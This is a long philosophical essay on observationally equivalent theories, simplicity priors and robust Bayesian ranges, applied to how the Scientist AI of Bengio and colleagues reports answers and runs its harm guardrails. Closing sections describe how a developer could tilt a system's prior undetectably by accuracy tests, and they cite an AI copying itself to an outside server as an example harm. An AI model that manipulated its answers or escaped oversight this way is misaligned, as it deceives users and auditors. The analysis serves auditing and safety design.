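Terence Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with space in experience, so a brain in a vat would be wrong to believe that objects are spread out around it. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, replies that physics has already shown that space isn't quite as it appears, since relativity makes distances depend on the observer's motion, yet it is still true that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Christopher Peacocke imagines a flat world of sounds in which only sounds of similar pitch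 affect each other. Pitch then acts in some ways like a third dimension, but Peacocke denies that it is one. Chalmers answers that if our own third dimension turned out to be pitch, and we experienced it just as we experience depth now, we would say we had discovered what part of space consists of.

If Chalmers is right, a system can answer many questions about the external world without deciding whether we live in a simulation, because statements like "there is a table in the kitchen" are true either way. But his argument doesn't make the simulation theory equivalent to the theory that we don't live in one. The two theories still differ on whether anyone created our world and whether a computer is running it, and the system's answers to those questions depend on how it divides its weight between them.

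### Who exists and who suffers

Merging equivalent theories loses the most when they disagree about what happens to people. Suppose Yudkowsky's spaceship has a crew of 1,000 and will run out of food after contact ends. In one theory the crew starve to death, and in the other they vanish before they go hungry. If these are the only two theories left, odds of 16 to 1 for the first give an expected 941 deaths by starvation, while odds of 1 to 16 give 59. A system that has merged the theories can't calculate either number. A strict verificationist would say there is no fact about what happens to the crew, but few people would accept that as a reason not to pack more food.

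Other equivalent theories differ over whether far more people exist. In the many-worlds interpretation, someone who narrowly survives a random quantum event has counterparts in other branches who died. A rival theory with the same predictions treats those branches as only steps in a calculation, so the counterparts never existed. Similarly, the hosts of a perfect simulation might run our history once or a thousand times, and nobody inside could tell which. Bostrom argued in 2006 that running the same brain twice produces twice as much experience, in which case a thousand runs contain a thousand times as much pain as one.

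Philosophers disagree about how much such differences matter. Chalmers argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that life in a perfect simulation can be roughly as good as life outside one, so learning that we are simulated need not make our lives seem worse. His claim concerns the quality of each life and leaves open how many lives there are. That number matters a great deal to utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing, because they count people whether or not anybody can observe them.

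A system could merge theories for prediction but keep them apart wherever they disagree about something people care about. It would treat the kilogram and pound versions of a theory as one, and probably T(0) and T(v) as well, since nobody's welfare depends on absolute velocity. It would keep the two spaceship theories separate, but it would then need odds between them to estimate how many people will starve, and no observation made on Earth can supply those odds.

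## Whether a shorter description is a reason to believe

No observation made on Earth can show whether the spaceship's crew starve or vanish, but most people would bet heavily that they don't vanish. One explanation is that a universe where ships continue to exist is simpler than one where they disappear. A simplicity prior gives us a reason to believe one equivalent theory over another only if simpler theories are more likely to be true; otherwise it just ranks them by how easy they are to write down.

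### The ship beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky defends the bet in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008). His main example is a photon, a particle of light, that travels so far into empty space that it can never affect the sender again. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to believe that the photon disappears at that point, because its disappearance would violate conservation of energy and make physics depend on what one particular person can still detect.

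He added the spaceship to show why such beliefs matter, since sending colonists far away makes sense only if they will still exist after contact ends.

Yudkowsky argues that we believe in a set of general laws, the simplest we have found that fit a huge amount of evidence. These laws imply that the photon continues to exist, so anyone who believes them is already committed to this "implied invisible". He thinks it isn't quite right to base the belief on a prior that favours continued existence because it is simpler. The laws don't imply that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out. Without a reason to believe in such "additional invisibles", he suggests leaving them at their prior probability.

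A commenter on the post objects that conservation of energy is a generalisation from cases that people could check. Those cases fit two laws equally well, one that holds everywhere and one that holds only where events can still affect us. Only the universal law implies that the photon survives, so Yudkowsky still needs simplicity to choose between the laws before he can call the photon an implied invisible. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), he adds that people on Earth can meaningfully talk about the lost ship, because they saw the shipyard that built it and know the general laws that link such causes to their effects. That is a good answer to a verificationist, but it doesn't favour the universal law, because supporters of the restricted law have the same evidence from the shipyard.

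A better argument for the universal law is that every observer has a different horizon. From the ship, the Earth passes out of reach, and another commenter asks whether the crew should worry that the Earth will stop existing during their journey. The restricted law has to specify whose horizon counts, though nothing else in physics gives any observer a special status. This also makes the law longer in most languages. But a language designed for predicting one person's observations could have that person built in, and the restricted law might then need no extra bits.

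### Simplicity against scepticism

Philosophers have used simplicity in a similar way to argue against scepticism about the external world. The sceptic's standard example is a brain in a vat, whose experiences all come from a computer. Jonathan Vogel argued in 1990 that real objects explain our experiences better than such a computer does. For example, two solid objects never occupy the same place, and Vogel thinks this follows from what physical objects are. The computer has only files that record simulated positions, so its program needs an extra rule to stop two files from recording the same position. As with perfect simulations, the vat theory is longer in a language built around our physics, but it can be shorter in one built around the computer's world.

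The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses an older argument of this kind, from Reichenbach, in *Ockham's Razors* (2015). Reichenbach argued that an external object can be the common cause of experiences that would otherwise match only by coincidence. Sober replies that even if the experiences have a common cause, it could lie inside the mind. Simplicity also favours the sceptic about external objects in one respect, since a world containing a single mind has far fewer things.

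In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) relies on probability instead of counting rules or objects. The bare theory that you are a brain in a vat allows almost any experience. To illustrate what most possible experiences are like, Huemer had a computer generate 200 images of 1,000 × 1,000 randomly coloured pixels, and all of them looked like static. The scientists running the vat might want something more orderly, but they could just as well aim for constant pleasure, a funny story or the sensation of purple. Their equipment might also have delays and their program bugs. An ordinary life in the early twenty-first century, with no visible bugs, would be very unlikely. Orderly experience is much more likely if we perceive a real world of lasting objects.

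The sceptic can respond by adding that the scientists wanted to produce exactly this kind of life and were able to. This raises the theory's likelihood but lowers its prior by the same factor. Suppose one vat in a million would produce experiences as orderly as ours. The bare vat theory then has a likelihood of one in a million. The more specific theory has a likelihood of 1, but its prior is a million times lower, so the sceptic gains nothing. Huemer gave the same answer when the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the real world can't compete directly with a simulation of the real world.

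If the specific theory is observationally equivalent to the theory that we perceive a real world, the factor of a million comes entirely from the prior. Huemer's argument for that factor treats the scientists' possible aims and abilities as roughly equally probable, so it depends on how we divide up the possibilities. He discusses a 100-mile journey that took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally probable, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally probable, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3 because the speed causes the duration, but he has no general rule for choosing a division, and the choice is much like choosing a description language. He can fairly reply that no sceptic has offered a natural division on which experiences like ours are typical for brains in vats.

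### Why simplicity works in science

*When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer 2009) examines four explanations of why scientists are right to prefer simple theories. Huemer finds that none of them applies to either of two well-known philosophical disputes, including the one over whether mental states are physical. The explanations also don't apply to theories that make identical predictions.

Huemer prefers the explanation that simple theories tend to make more specific predictions. Suppose your lamp and your computer go off in the same minute. Either there was a power failure, or the bulb burned out and the computer happened to crash. If each device was equally likely to fail at any minute of a six-hour evening, the chance of both failing in the same minute is 1 in 360. A power failure makes that coincidence certain, so the evidence favours the simpler theory by 360 to 1.

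In another version of the example, you come home after six months and find both devices off. Assuming that both come back on when the power does, a power failure would explain this only if it were still in progress. For a three-hour failure at a random time in those six months, the chance of that is only about 1 in 1,460. A burnt-out bulb and a crashed computer would still be off, whenever they failed. The evidence now favours two separate causes, and the simplicity of a single cause no longer seems to matter. Huemer concludes that likelihood also explains our judgement in the first version. Since equivalent theories have equal likelihoods, this explanation gives no reason to prefer the shorter one.

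Another explanation is that simplicity has a good track record. Scientists who preferred simple theories have often turned out to be right, but we know this because later observations supported those theories. Observations can't support one equivalent theory over another, so the track record includes no successes in choosing between such theories.

Huemer's third explanation starts from the fact that theories can be arbitrarily complex. Since the probabilities of infinitely many levels of complexity must add up to one, they must approach zero as complexity increases. But the third level could still be more probable than the first, so the argument doesn't show that a 100-bit theory is more probable than a 104-bit one.

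The most useful defence of simplicity priors is that there are many more long theories than short ones, so each long theory gets a smaller share of the probability. Yudkowsky makes this argument when he notes that a 100-bit model has about 2^100 competitors of similar length. The argument doesn't require the world to be simple. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the true theory is one of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, and a 99% chance that it is one of the roughly one million strings of 20 bits. Each 10-bit theory is still about ten times as probable as each 20-bit theory. But a different language can put different theories in the 10-bit group, so we can't use the argument to decide which of two equivalent theories belongs there.

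Sober similarly thinks that simplicity matters in science when it goes along with something more basic, either higher likelihood or better predictions. In 1973, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's predictive accuracy from its fit to the data and its number of adjustable parameters. Extra parameters can reduce accuracy because they let the model fit random noise. McIntyre argues in *Parsimony and Overfitting* (2026) that this explains why simplicity works in science but doesn't support its use in philosophy, where the data aren't noisy in the same way. Overfitting is an even weaker reason to leave out a quantity like absolute velocity, which affects no prediction and so can't make a model fit noise.

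Some philosophers still defend simplicity in metaphysics. L. A. Paul argues that if simplicity leads to the truth in science, it should do so in metaphysics too. Her argument would be reasonable if nobody knew why simplicity works in science, but the best explanations depend on theories making different predictions. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes further than this objection and denies that the simpler of two theories is more probable when other things are equal.

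### Adding a claim and denying it

One ranking is the same in every description language. A theory that adds a claim to another theory can never be more probable than the theory it extends. Let A be the claim that our physics is right about everything people on Earth can observe, and let B be the claim that the lost ship still exists. Then

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so neither can be larger than P(A). Every complete theory that makes "A and B" true also makes A true. This holds in any description language, even though changing the language changes the theories' weights.

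But the system's theories have to exclude one another. If a designer listed A and "A and B" as rivals and gave "A and B" a shorter codeword, "A and B" would get more weight than A, which is impossible if the weights are probabilities. This was a problem for a simplicity prior that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, every straight line y = a + bx also satisfies y = a + bx + cx² with c = 0, so the claim that some straight line is correct can't be more probable than the claim that some equation of the second kind is correct. Huemer avoids the problem by requiring c to be nonzero in the second equation. The two claims then exclude each other, and either can be more probable.

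The ranking doesn't settle whether the ship exists. Here two languages divide the same probability between the two possibilities:

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| A, and the ship still exists | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| A, and the ship has vanished | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A is more probable than either extension in both languages. But given A, the probability that the ship still exists is 94% in the first language and 6% in the second.

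Sober distinguishes two versions of Occam's razor that people often confuse. Suppose A explains the evidence without B. Under the razor of silence, we stop asserting B, while under the razor of denial, we assert that B is false. Fleig-Goldstein, in slides on Sober's book, compares them to agnosticism and atheism. Psychologists have used both. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought a science of behaviour could do without claims about inner states, but did not deny that they exist. C. Lloyd Morgan held that if a lower mental faculty is enough to explain an animal's behaviour, we should deny that a higher one is present.

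According to Sober, the ranking justifies asserting A without asserting B, because people who assert less run less risk of being wrong. It doesn't justify denying B, since "A and not B" also adds a claim to A. But avoiding error can't be the only goal, because the best policy would then be to assert nothing. And a system that has to give a probability for B can't stay silent about it.

A short denial is easy to mistake for no claim at all. T(0) adds to Newtonian mechanics the claim that the solar system is at absolute rest. That is as much an addition as the claim that it moves at 30 kilometres per second, though a zero takes less space to write. Yudkowsky's universal law of energy conservation also goes beyond the claim that energy is conserved wherever people can check. The law may well deserve belief, but the ranking is not a reason to believe it.

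### Agnosticism and ordinary knowledge

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism allows scientists to remain agnostic about everything unobservable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to think, as many readers do, that he believes equivalent theories force us to be agnostic. He holds that to make full use of a theory, we need only believe it is right about everything observable. Critics answer that this belief is already risky, because future observations could prove it wrong. Van Fraassen accepts that risk, but he says it is not a principle of knowledge that "one might as well hang for a sheep as a lamb", and he sees no reason to take a bigger risk by believing claims about unobservable things too.

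This is persuasive for absolute velocity, but it doesn't require agnosticism about the ship. Van Fraassen counts something as observable if people could see it from a suitable position, even if nobody is there, and the ship meets that standard.

The main objection to agnosticism is that every belief about the external world has a sceptical rival that predicts the same observations. If equal likelihoods left a question undetermined, we would have to suspend judgment about almost everything. Under Chalmers's translation, our belief in the kitchen table can be true even if we live in a simulation, but the translation doesn't help with every rival. Bertrand Russell imagined that the world came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. On that theory there was no yesterday, and no future observation could count against it.

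Kyle Stanford treats the two kinds of rival differently. The different values of v only add claims that, according to Newtonian physics itself, we can't have evidence for, so we can drop those claims and keep the physics. Doing the same with Russell's rival would mean giving up our beliefs about the past. This is a good reason to want a limit on agnosticism, but it doesn't show that a real past is more probable than Russell's alternative.

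### Possible limits

One proposal follows Kitcher's advice to consider only rivals that someone has seriously put forward. Another is to treat a question as settled if every language in actual use gives the same ranking. A third uses the translation constants, because switching between two languages can't reverse a gap in length larger than the sum of the constants for translating in each direction. If these constants are at most 200 bits for all reasonable languages, any gap above 400 bits in one of them leaves the ranking the same in the others.

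Suppose that, in a language built around our physics, a law that makes the ship vanish takes 60 extra bits, and a perfect simulation takes 650. Russell's world would seem to need far more, because it has to start with every fossil and memory in place. But a program can calculate the ordinary history of the universe and add that only the last five minutes were real. Specifying the starting time to within five minutes takes about 50 bits, and the rest might take 20. The three limits then give these results:

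| Question | Only serious rivals | Only languages in use | Only gaps up to 400 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the solar system at absolute rest? | Settled in favour of rest | Open | Open |
| Does the lost ship still exist? | Settled | Settled | Open |
| Was there a yesterday? | Settled | Settled | Open |
| Do we live in a perfect simulation? | Open | Settled against | Settled against |

Considering only serious rivals gives a strange answer about absolute rest. Newton believed the solar system was at rest in absolute space, and nobody has seriously proposed that it moves at some particular speed, so his view is favoured only because it has no serious rival. The rivals considered also depend on what people happen to have thought of. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted. When Aristotle's mechanics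 was dominant, for instance, the available evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton.

A theorem supports the 400-bit limit, but the limit doesn't settle whether yesterday existed. If reasonable languages were as close as Levin hoped, with constants of perhaps ten bits each, the limit would fall to 20 bits, which is low enough to settle that yesterday existed. The claim that T(0) is 30 bits simpler than T(v) would also hold, unless we counted the code that records the velocity of a distant star as a reasonable language. Someone still has to decide which languages are reasonable, and Muhlstein's symmetry argument applies to that decision.

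Comparing descriptions only in languages people actually use comes closest to ordinary judgment. But the people who made these languages already believed in lasting objects and a real past. The languages' agreement on a ranking is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is true, though it does show that the ranking isn't an accident of one designer's choices.

Huemer (2016) suggests testing theories by how they explain the data instead. The scientists running a vat could have produced almost any experience, and whatever created Russell's world could have given it almost any false past. Huemer calls such theories sceptical. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves also contradicted common sense, but it was a serious theory because it fitted only certain motions of the planets. By this test, T(v) and Bohm's theory are serious rivals, since their laws allow only certain observations. The test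 is sensible because it gives a reason to trust ordinary beliefs about tables and what happened yesterday without claiming to know the solar system's absolute velocity, though that reason still depends on how Huemer divides up the possibilities.

### When background theories change

Laudan and Leplin argue that new instruments and background theories can end an equivalence. If so, few questions are permanently undetermined. They add that theories with the same observable consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) explains this with Laudan and Leplin's example of continental drift. If the continents have moved, their climates must have changed, and the magnetism in rocks of different ages must point in different directions. Measurements of the rocks support continental drift, and so support the claim that climates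 changed, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism.

A theory can therefore gain support from a broader theory that its rival doesn't fit into. Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, argues that empirical evidence can decide between the two theories even though they make the same predictions. He thinks virtues such as simplicity are not enough for an objective choice.

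In Bayesian terms, this is indirect learning, which can matter a great deal in practice because scientists usually compare theories of limited scope. But the odds between complete and equivalent systems of the world never change. Critics of Laudan and Leplin also note that a theory may always have some equivalent rival, even if it isn't the same one each time.

The lost ship illustrates both points. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating forever, no signal from the ship will ever reach the Earth. But if astronomers found that the acceleration will end, a signal might eventually arrive, and people could find out whether the crew had survived.

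## What a system should report

Before any signal arrives, people may ask an AI system whether the lost ship still exists. Suppose only two theories remain. In theory A the ship continues its journey, and in theory B it vanished when contact ended. Both theories make the same predictions, but one description language gives odds of 16 to 1 for A, and another gives 16 to 1 for B.

The system could report a single probability, a range that covers several priors, the word "undetermined", or a separate answer for each theory. The table compares these outputs for the ship and for an observable question, whether it will rain in Montreal tomorrow. Both theories give rain a probability of 0.7.

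| Output | Does the ship still exist? | Will it rain tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 0.94 in the first language, 0.06 in the second | 0.7 |
| Range over the two languages | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.7 |
| Range over every prior | 0 to 1 | 0.7 |
| "Undetermined" | Undetermined | 0.7 |
| Answer for each theory | Yes if A, no if B | 0.7 if A, 0.7 if B |

A single probability is the easiest report to use, for instance in estimating how many of the crew survive. But a user who sees only a 0.94 for the ship can't tell it from a 0.94 based on thousands of weather records.

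The range of 0.06 to 0.94 shows the difference, and it stays the same if we add every weighted average of the two priors to the set. According to a result in *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024), the bounds for a set that contains all such averages come from its extreme members, which here are the two original priors.

Giving a separate answer for each theory requires no prior over the theories. "If A, the ship exists" tells the user very little, but other conditional answers are more useful. Records from the shipyard might show that, if A is true, the crew's food will probably last two years. The user can see that this answer is based on evidence and that only the choice between A and B isn't. But a question can involve infinitely many equivalent theories, such as one for each possible absolute velocity, so the system would have to group them by their answers. Someone deciding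 how much food to pack would also still need odds on the theories.

### One prior where data can correct it

A system can report ranges without giving up what it has learned from data. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) split the prior into the weights assigned to groups of equivalent theories, which data can revise, and the division of each group's weight among its members, which data can't revise. They use a single prior for the group weights, because its influence fades as data accumulate, and allow every possible division within each group. They then report the lowest and highest probability that a claim can have after updating.

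For theories that make a claim either true or false, the bounds are easy to find:

lowest probability = combined weight of the groups in which every theory makes the claim true

highest probability = combined weight of the groups in which at least one theory does

We get the lowest probability for a claim by putting each group's whole weight on a member that makes the claim false, if there is one, so only groups without such a member count towards the claim. We get the highest by putting each group's whole weight on a member that makes the claim true, if there is one.

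Suppose the Newtonian theories T(0) and T(v) have a combined weight of 0.8, and a rival theory without absolute space has the other 0.2. The claim that the solar system is at rest in absolute space is true in T(0) and false in the other two, so its probability can be anything from 0 to 0.8. If an experiment reduces the combined weight of the Newtonian theories to 0.2, the range becomes 0 to 0.2. A system that answered "undetermined" both times would leave out what the experiment showed.

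The method also works for quantities. In Lim's policy example, the effects in two populations differ by at most 1. Suppose the posterior for the measured effect is normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Claim about the other population | Range now | Range with unlimited data, if the measured effect is exactly 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is positive | 97.7% to almost 100% | 100% |
| The effect is greater than 2 | 2.3% to 97.7% | 0% to 100% |

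More data settle the first claim but slightly widen the range for the second, because they rule out the small possibility that the measured effect was extreme enough to decide that claim.

Giacomini and Kitagawa also define an interval that has at least a given probability under every prior in the set. In this example, the 90% interval for the effect in the other population runs from about 0.18 to 3.82. A statistician who treated all differences between −1 and 1 as equally probable would report about 0.75 to 3.25, which is 32% narrower. Giacomini and Kitagawa use this percentage to measure how much information comes from choosing a prior that the data cannot revise.

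The percentage can be large in real research. When the method was applied to a standard model of monetary policy, all the reported 90% intervals included zero, so the direction of the effects remained open at that level. The analysis found that when researchers assume only the signs of some effects, the usual single-prior results depend largely on the part of the prior that data can't revise.

### Smaller sets of priors

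Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) point out that the set of all priors is huge and may well contain unrealistic ones, such as a prior that is certain of an extreme scenario. In the ship example, one prior gives B a probability of 1. If Russell's theory that the world began five minutes ago is in the same group as ordinary physics, the probability that there was a yesterday can be as low as 0. The method then gives a range of 0 to 1 for almost every belief that has a sceptical rival, so anyone who wants to limit agnosticism needs a smaller set of priors.

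*Estimation under Ambiguity* (2019) proposes a compromise between using one prior and using all of them. The researcher picks a benchmark prior and includes only priors within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. This divergence is the average number of extra bits that a code designed for the benchmark would need if the other prior were correct.

This works well when the researcher has some reason to trust the benchmark, but for the ship, the choice of benchmark brings back the original problem. If we allow a distance of half a bit, the probability that the ship exists ranges from 67% to 100% with a benchmark from the first language, and from 0% to 33% with one from the second. Two laboratories could therefore both report ranges as a precaution and still contradict each other.

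Lim found a different problem with some restricted sets. In a version of the policy example, suppose the effect in the first population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and a test finds the right value 90% of the time. The effect in the second population is again within 1 of the effect in the first. The researchers also require every prior in their set to give the second population an average effect of zero. A cautious official judges the policy by its lowest expected effect under any prior in the set.

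Before the test, every prior gives the policy an expected effect of 0. After a favourable result, the lowest expected effect is 0.8, and after an unfavourable one it is −2.4. The two results are equally likely, so the official's valuation after the test will average −0.8. Planning to look at the evidence therefore makes the policy seem worse. This happens because the 0.8 comes from a prior that assumes average effects of −1 and 1 in the two cases, while the −2.4 comes from a different prior, which assumes −3 and 3.

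Lim proves when this mismatch can't occur for sets whose priors all make the same predictions. The set must allow any permitted division of weight within one group of equivalent theories to be combined with any permitted division within another. Lim calls this partially identified ambiguity. Giacomini and Kitagawa's full set meets the condition, as do sets that restrict each group separately. When it holds, a more informative experiment is never worth less to a cautious decision maker.

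A short list of description languages usually fails Lim's test, because each language fixes the odds in every group of equivalent theories at once. Suppose A and B are equivalent, and so are C and D. If one language favours A and C and the other favours B and D, neither provides a prior that favours both A and D. Designers who want to report ranges over several languages should add priors for the missing combinations. The problem doesn't arise when A and B are the only theories.

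Data can't decide among the priors in the set, even if the system gives each one a probability. Lim notes that data leave those probabilities unchanged, because all the priors make the same predictions.

### One number or a range

Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever rational to have a range of probabilities for a claim. In 2010, Adam Elga argued that it isn't, using two bets offered one after the other. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever happens.

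For someone with a range of 0.06 to 0.94, the expected value of each bet runs from a loss of about $8.50 to a gain of about $13.50. A cautious person who accepts only bets that have a positive expected value under every prior refuses both and misses a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks that a rational person who knew both bets were coming would not refuse both, and that no plausible rule for acting on ranges prevents this. Defenders of ranges can reply that the person should judge the two bets as a package, which is worth $5 under every prior. Elga objects that once the first bet is gone, it shouldn't affect whether the second is worth taking.

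James Joyce defended ranges in the same year, arguing that a single probability can be far more definite than the evidence supports. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and treat every bias as equally probable. You must then assign a probability of exactly 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is very slightly higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that knowing nothing about the coin could justify such a definite opinion. A probability of 16/17 that the ship exists is just as definite, and it rests only on a difference of four bits in description length.

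A common objection to wide ranges is that people who start with them can't learn. If the set contains every prior over theories with different predictions, a range of 0 to 1 can stay there however much evidence comes in. This is a serious problem for rain and coins, and Giacomini and Kitagawa avoid it by using one prior for everything that data can revise. For the choice between A and B, the range should stay the same, because the two theories make identical predictions and no data can favor either.

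Another advantage of single probabilities is that we can score them against outcomes. Under the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If you believe that rain has a probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25. Whatever probability you believe, reporting it honestly gives the lowest expected penalty. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no single-number score encourages honesty in this way for ranges of probabilities. They did find a rule that works for people who make decisions in certain cautious ways, using a series of scores in which later ones break ties in earlier ones.

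This is a good reason to prefer single numbers for weather forecasts, but it doesn't apply to the ship. A Brier score requires an outcome, and nobody on Earth will ever learn whether the ship existed. So no score could reward the system for answering 0.94 rather than 0.06, or for giving either number rather than a range. Training can penalise the system only for departing from the posterior that its own prior implies.

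Elga's argument is harder to dismiss, because people have to make decisions whose results they will never see, such as packing food for the crew. Someone who judges each such decision by its worst case may reject two measures that together would certainly help. That is a reason for the decision-maker to settle on odds and use them consistently, but the system doesn't have to supply those odds. If it does, it should show where they came from. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) recommends publishing ranges alongside the usual single-prior results. That seems the best policy for a machine too, with separate answers for each theory when the range is wide.

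A decision may not depend on the odds, so it helps to check this before choosing them. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study how a central bank should set interest rates when data can't fully identify the effects of its actions. One of their rules minimises the worst expected loss over all versions of the model consistent with the data. They also show that if the bank announces its plans in advance, the best plan depends on its policy shocks only as a group. The bank can therefore know what to do even if no data could separate the shocks.

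### The Scientist AI's answers

The Scientist AI would normally answer a question about the ship with a single probability. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe several other outputs that look like ways to express doubt, but none would warn a user that the answer depends on the description language.

One option is a three-way answer: True if the probability is close to 1, False if it is close to 0, and Unknown otherwise. With thresholds of 99% and 1%, the two laboratories' machines, which assign probabilities of about 99.9% and 0.1% to absolute rest, would report True and False respectively. Both would report Unknown for the next toss of a fair coin. "Unknown" means that the probability is not extreme and doesn't indicate whether evidence could bear on the question.

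The system can also judge statements about intervals, such as "the posterior probability that the ship exists is between 0.90 and 0.98". Bengio and colleagues point out that once the data and the prior are fixed, such a statement is a definite mathematical claim, even if it concerns something unobservable, like a person's intentions. They add a safety margin because the neural network only approximates the posterior. If the network's error is at most 0.02 and its output is 0.94, the posterior must lie between 0.92 and 0.96, so the system can affirm the statement.

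A machine that used the second language could just as correctly report that the posterior is between 0.02 and 0.10. The margins cover computing error, so more computing power would narrow the two intervals but not bring them closer together. A user could easily mistake "between 0.92 and 0.96" for a full account of the uncertainty, when the posterior ranges from 0.06 to 0.94 across just two languages.

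The third output, "noprediction", means the system has withheld its answer. It comes from a layer of software separate from the trained network, which withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm too much, compared with withholding it. This check only concerns harm, so a harmless question about absolute rest would still get a number. Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large, for instance because the network approximates the posterior poorly or the meaning of a statement is unclear. That wouldn't help with absolute rest either, since each machine gives a probability close to 0 or 1 and may have computed it perfectly.

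The system could still give better answers. Its questions already have a premise, so a user could put theory A in the premise and ask about the crew's food. A designer could also add a separate output for questions on which equivalent theories disagree. Those questions are hard to find because no algorithm can recognise every pair of equivalent theories, but the system could at least report a range wherever it has proved two theories equivalent.

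### Observable and unobservable harm

The design's guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event with and without a proposed action. If the event is observable, equivalent theories agree on both probabilities, so the guardrail's decision doesn't depend on how the system divides weight between those theories.

A guardrail against unobservable harm can depend on which theory is used, even when the theories make the same predictions. Suppose designers want to prevent pain in beings that would behave exactly the same without it, so they block any action that multiplies the odds of harm by ten or more. In theory A, an action raises the probability of such pain from 1% to 30%. In theory B, which makes the same predictions, the probability stays at 1%. The guardrail therefore blocks the action under theory A but not under theory B.

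| Odds of A to B | Probability of harm if the action goes ahead | Increase in the odds of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 28% | 39 times | Blocked |
| 1 to 16 | 2.7% | 2.8 times | Allowed |

Each machine works as designed and has the right posterior for its prior, but only one protects the beings if A is true.

The guardrail could instead use the highest probability of harm under any prior. It would then block this action in both laboratories, since 30% is about 42 times the original odds. But if it considers every equivalent theory, it will find some in which almost any action causes hidden pain, and others in which doing nothing does. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and say that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis. When harm is unobservable, every case could carry that risk. A workable guardrail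 therefore has to limit which theories it considers, and evidence can't set that limit.

In practice, most harms that worry AI developers leave evidence. The paper's examples include an AI system that copies itself to an outside server and a chatbot that damages the mental health of many users. The chatbot's harm leaves evidence even though nobody can directly observe how a user feels.

### A test that changes the encoding

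Developers can often test whether an answer depends on the description language without first working out which theories are equivalent. They can train the system twice on the same data, with the same method but different encodings, and ask both versions the same questions, then repeat this with more data. If the versions disagree only because data are scarce, the disagreement should shrink towards zero as data are added, but on a latent question it can remain however much data they add.

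In the earlier example of two theories with different predictions, the gap between the languages shrank from 99 percentage points to less than half a point after 1,600 observations. For the ship, the gap starts at 88 points and does not change.

Economists already make a similar comparison. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) uses a model of the oil market to compare the results from a single prior with the range of results across all priors that the data cannot revise. The two are similar for the effects of a disruption to oil supply, so the choice of prior has little influence there. The paper also notes other applications in which that choice contributed much of the apparent information. The comparison is useful because researchers can't always tell in advance how much the choice of prior will matter.

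Two training runs can disagree by chance, so the developers should also train the system twice with the *same* encoding to measure how much disagreement chance produces. Disagreement between encodings can also persist because evidence arrives slowly or because, as Neth warned, computable approximations to the two priors may fail to converge. It can also grow before it settles, as it did for the two statisticians who measured only the sum of two numbers. The developers should compare the systems more than once, since what matters is whether the disagreement eventually disappears.

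Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both encodings may happen to favour the same theory. Two programming languages designed by people would probably both favour the theory that the ship still exists. To check a pair of theories, the developers can use an encoding that swaps the two theories' statements and changes nothing else. But if the theories are equivalent, this always produces a lasting disagreement, even for kilograms and pounds, where the disagreement is only about wording, and for Russell's five-minute world, where most people are confident of the answer. The test shows that evidence hasn't settled a question, but people still have to judge whether the question is real and whether to accept the answer that ordinary languages favour.

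### Who controls the answer

Because the posterior is unique, the trained system can't choose between 0.06 and 0.94 to influence people. But the people who set the prior effectively chose between those values when they picked the encoding, perhaps without noticing.

A developer who wanted the system to favour theory B over theory A could shift prior weight from A to B without changing any prediction. Tests of the system's accuracy, calibration and performance on new experiments would therefore not reveal the shift. An auditor would have to inspect the prior or compare the system's latent answers with those of a system that uses another encoding.

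The formal safeguards in the 2026 paper don't cover this case. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under rearrangements of future events that preserve the prior and leave the causal models unchanged. Swapping A and B changes which causal model is true, so the test excludes that swap, and the posteriors from both languages pass. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with this property is only as neutral as its prior is even. Their safety argument also assumes that the designers construct the prior neutrally, without aiming to steer what happens after the system is in use.

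That assumption rules out a developer who favours B to influence users, but it doesn't identify the neutral odds for A and B. Giving each theory equal weight produces even odds only if we count B as one theory. If we count two variants of B, in which the ship vanishes all at once or piece by piece, equal weights make the odds 2 to 1 against the ship's existence.

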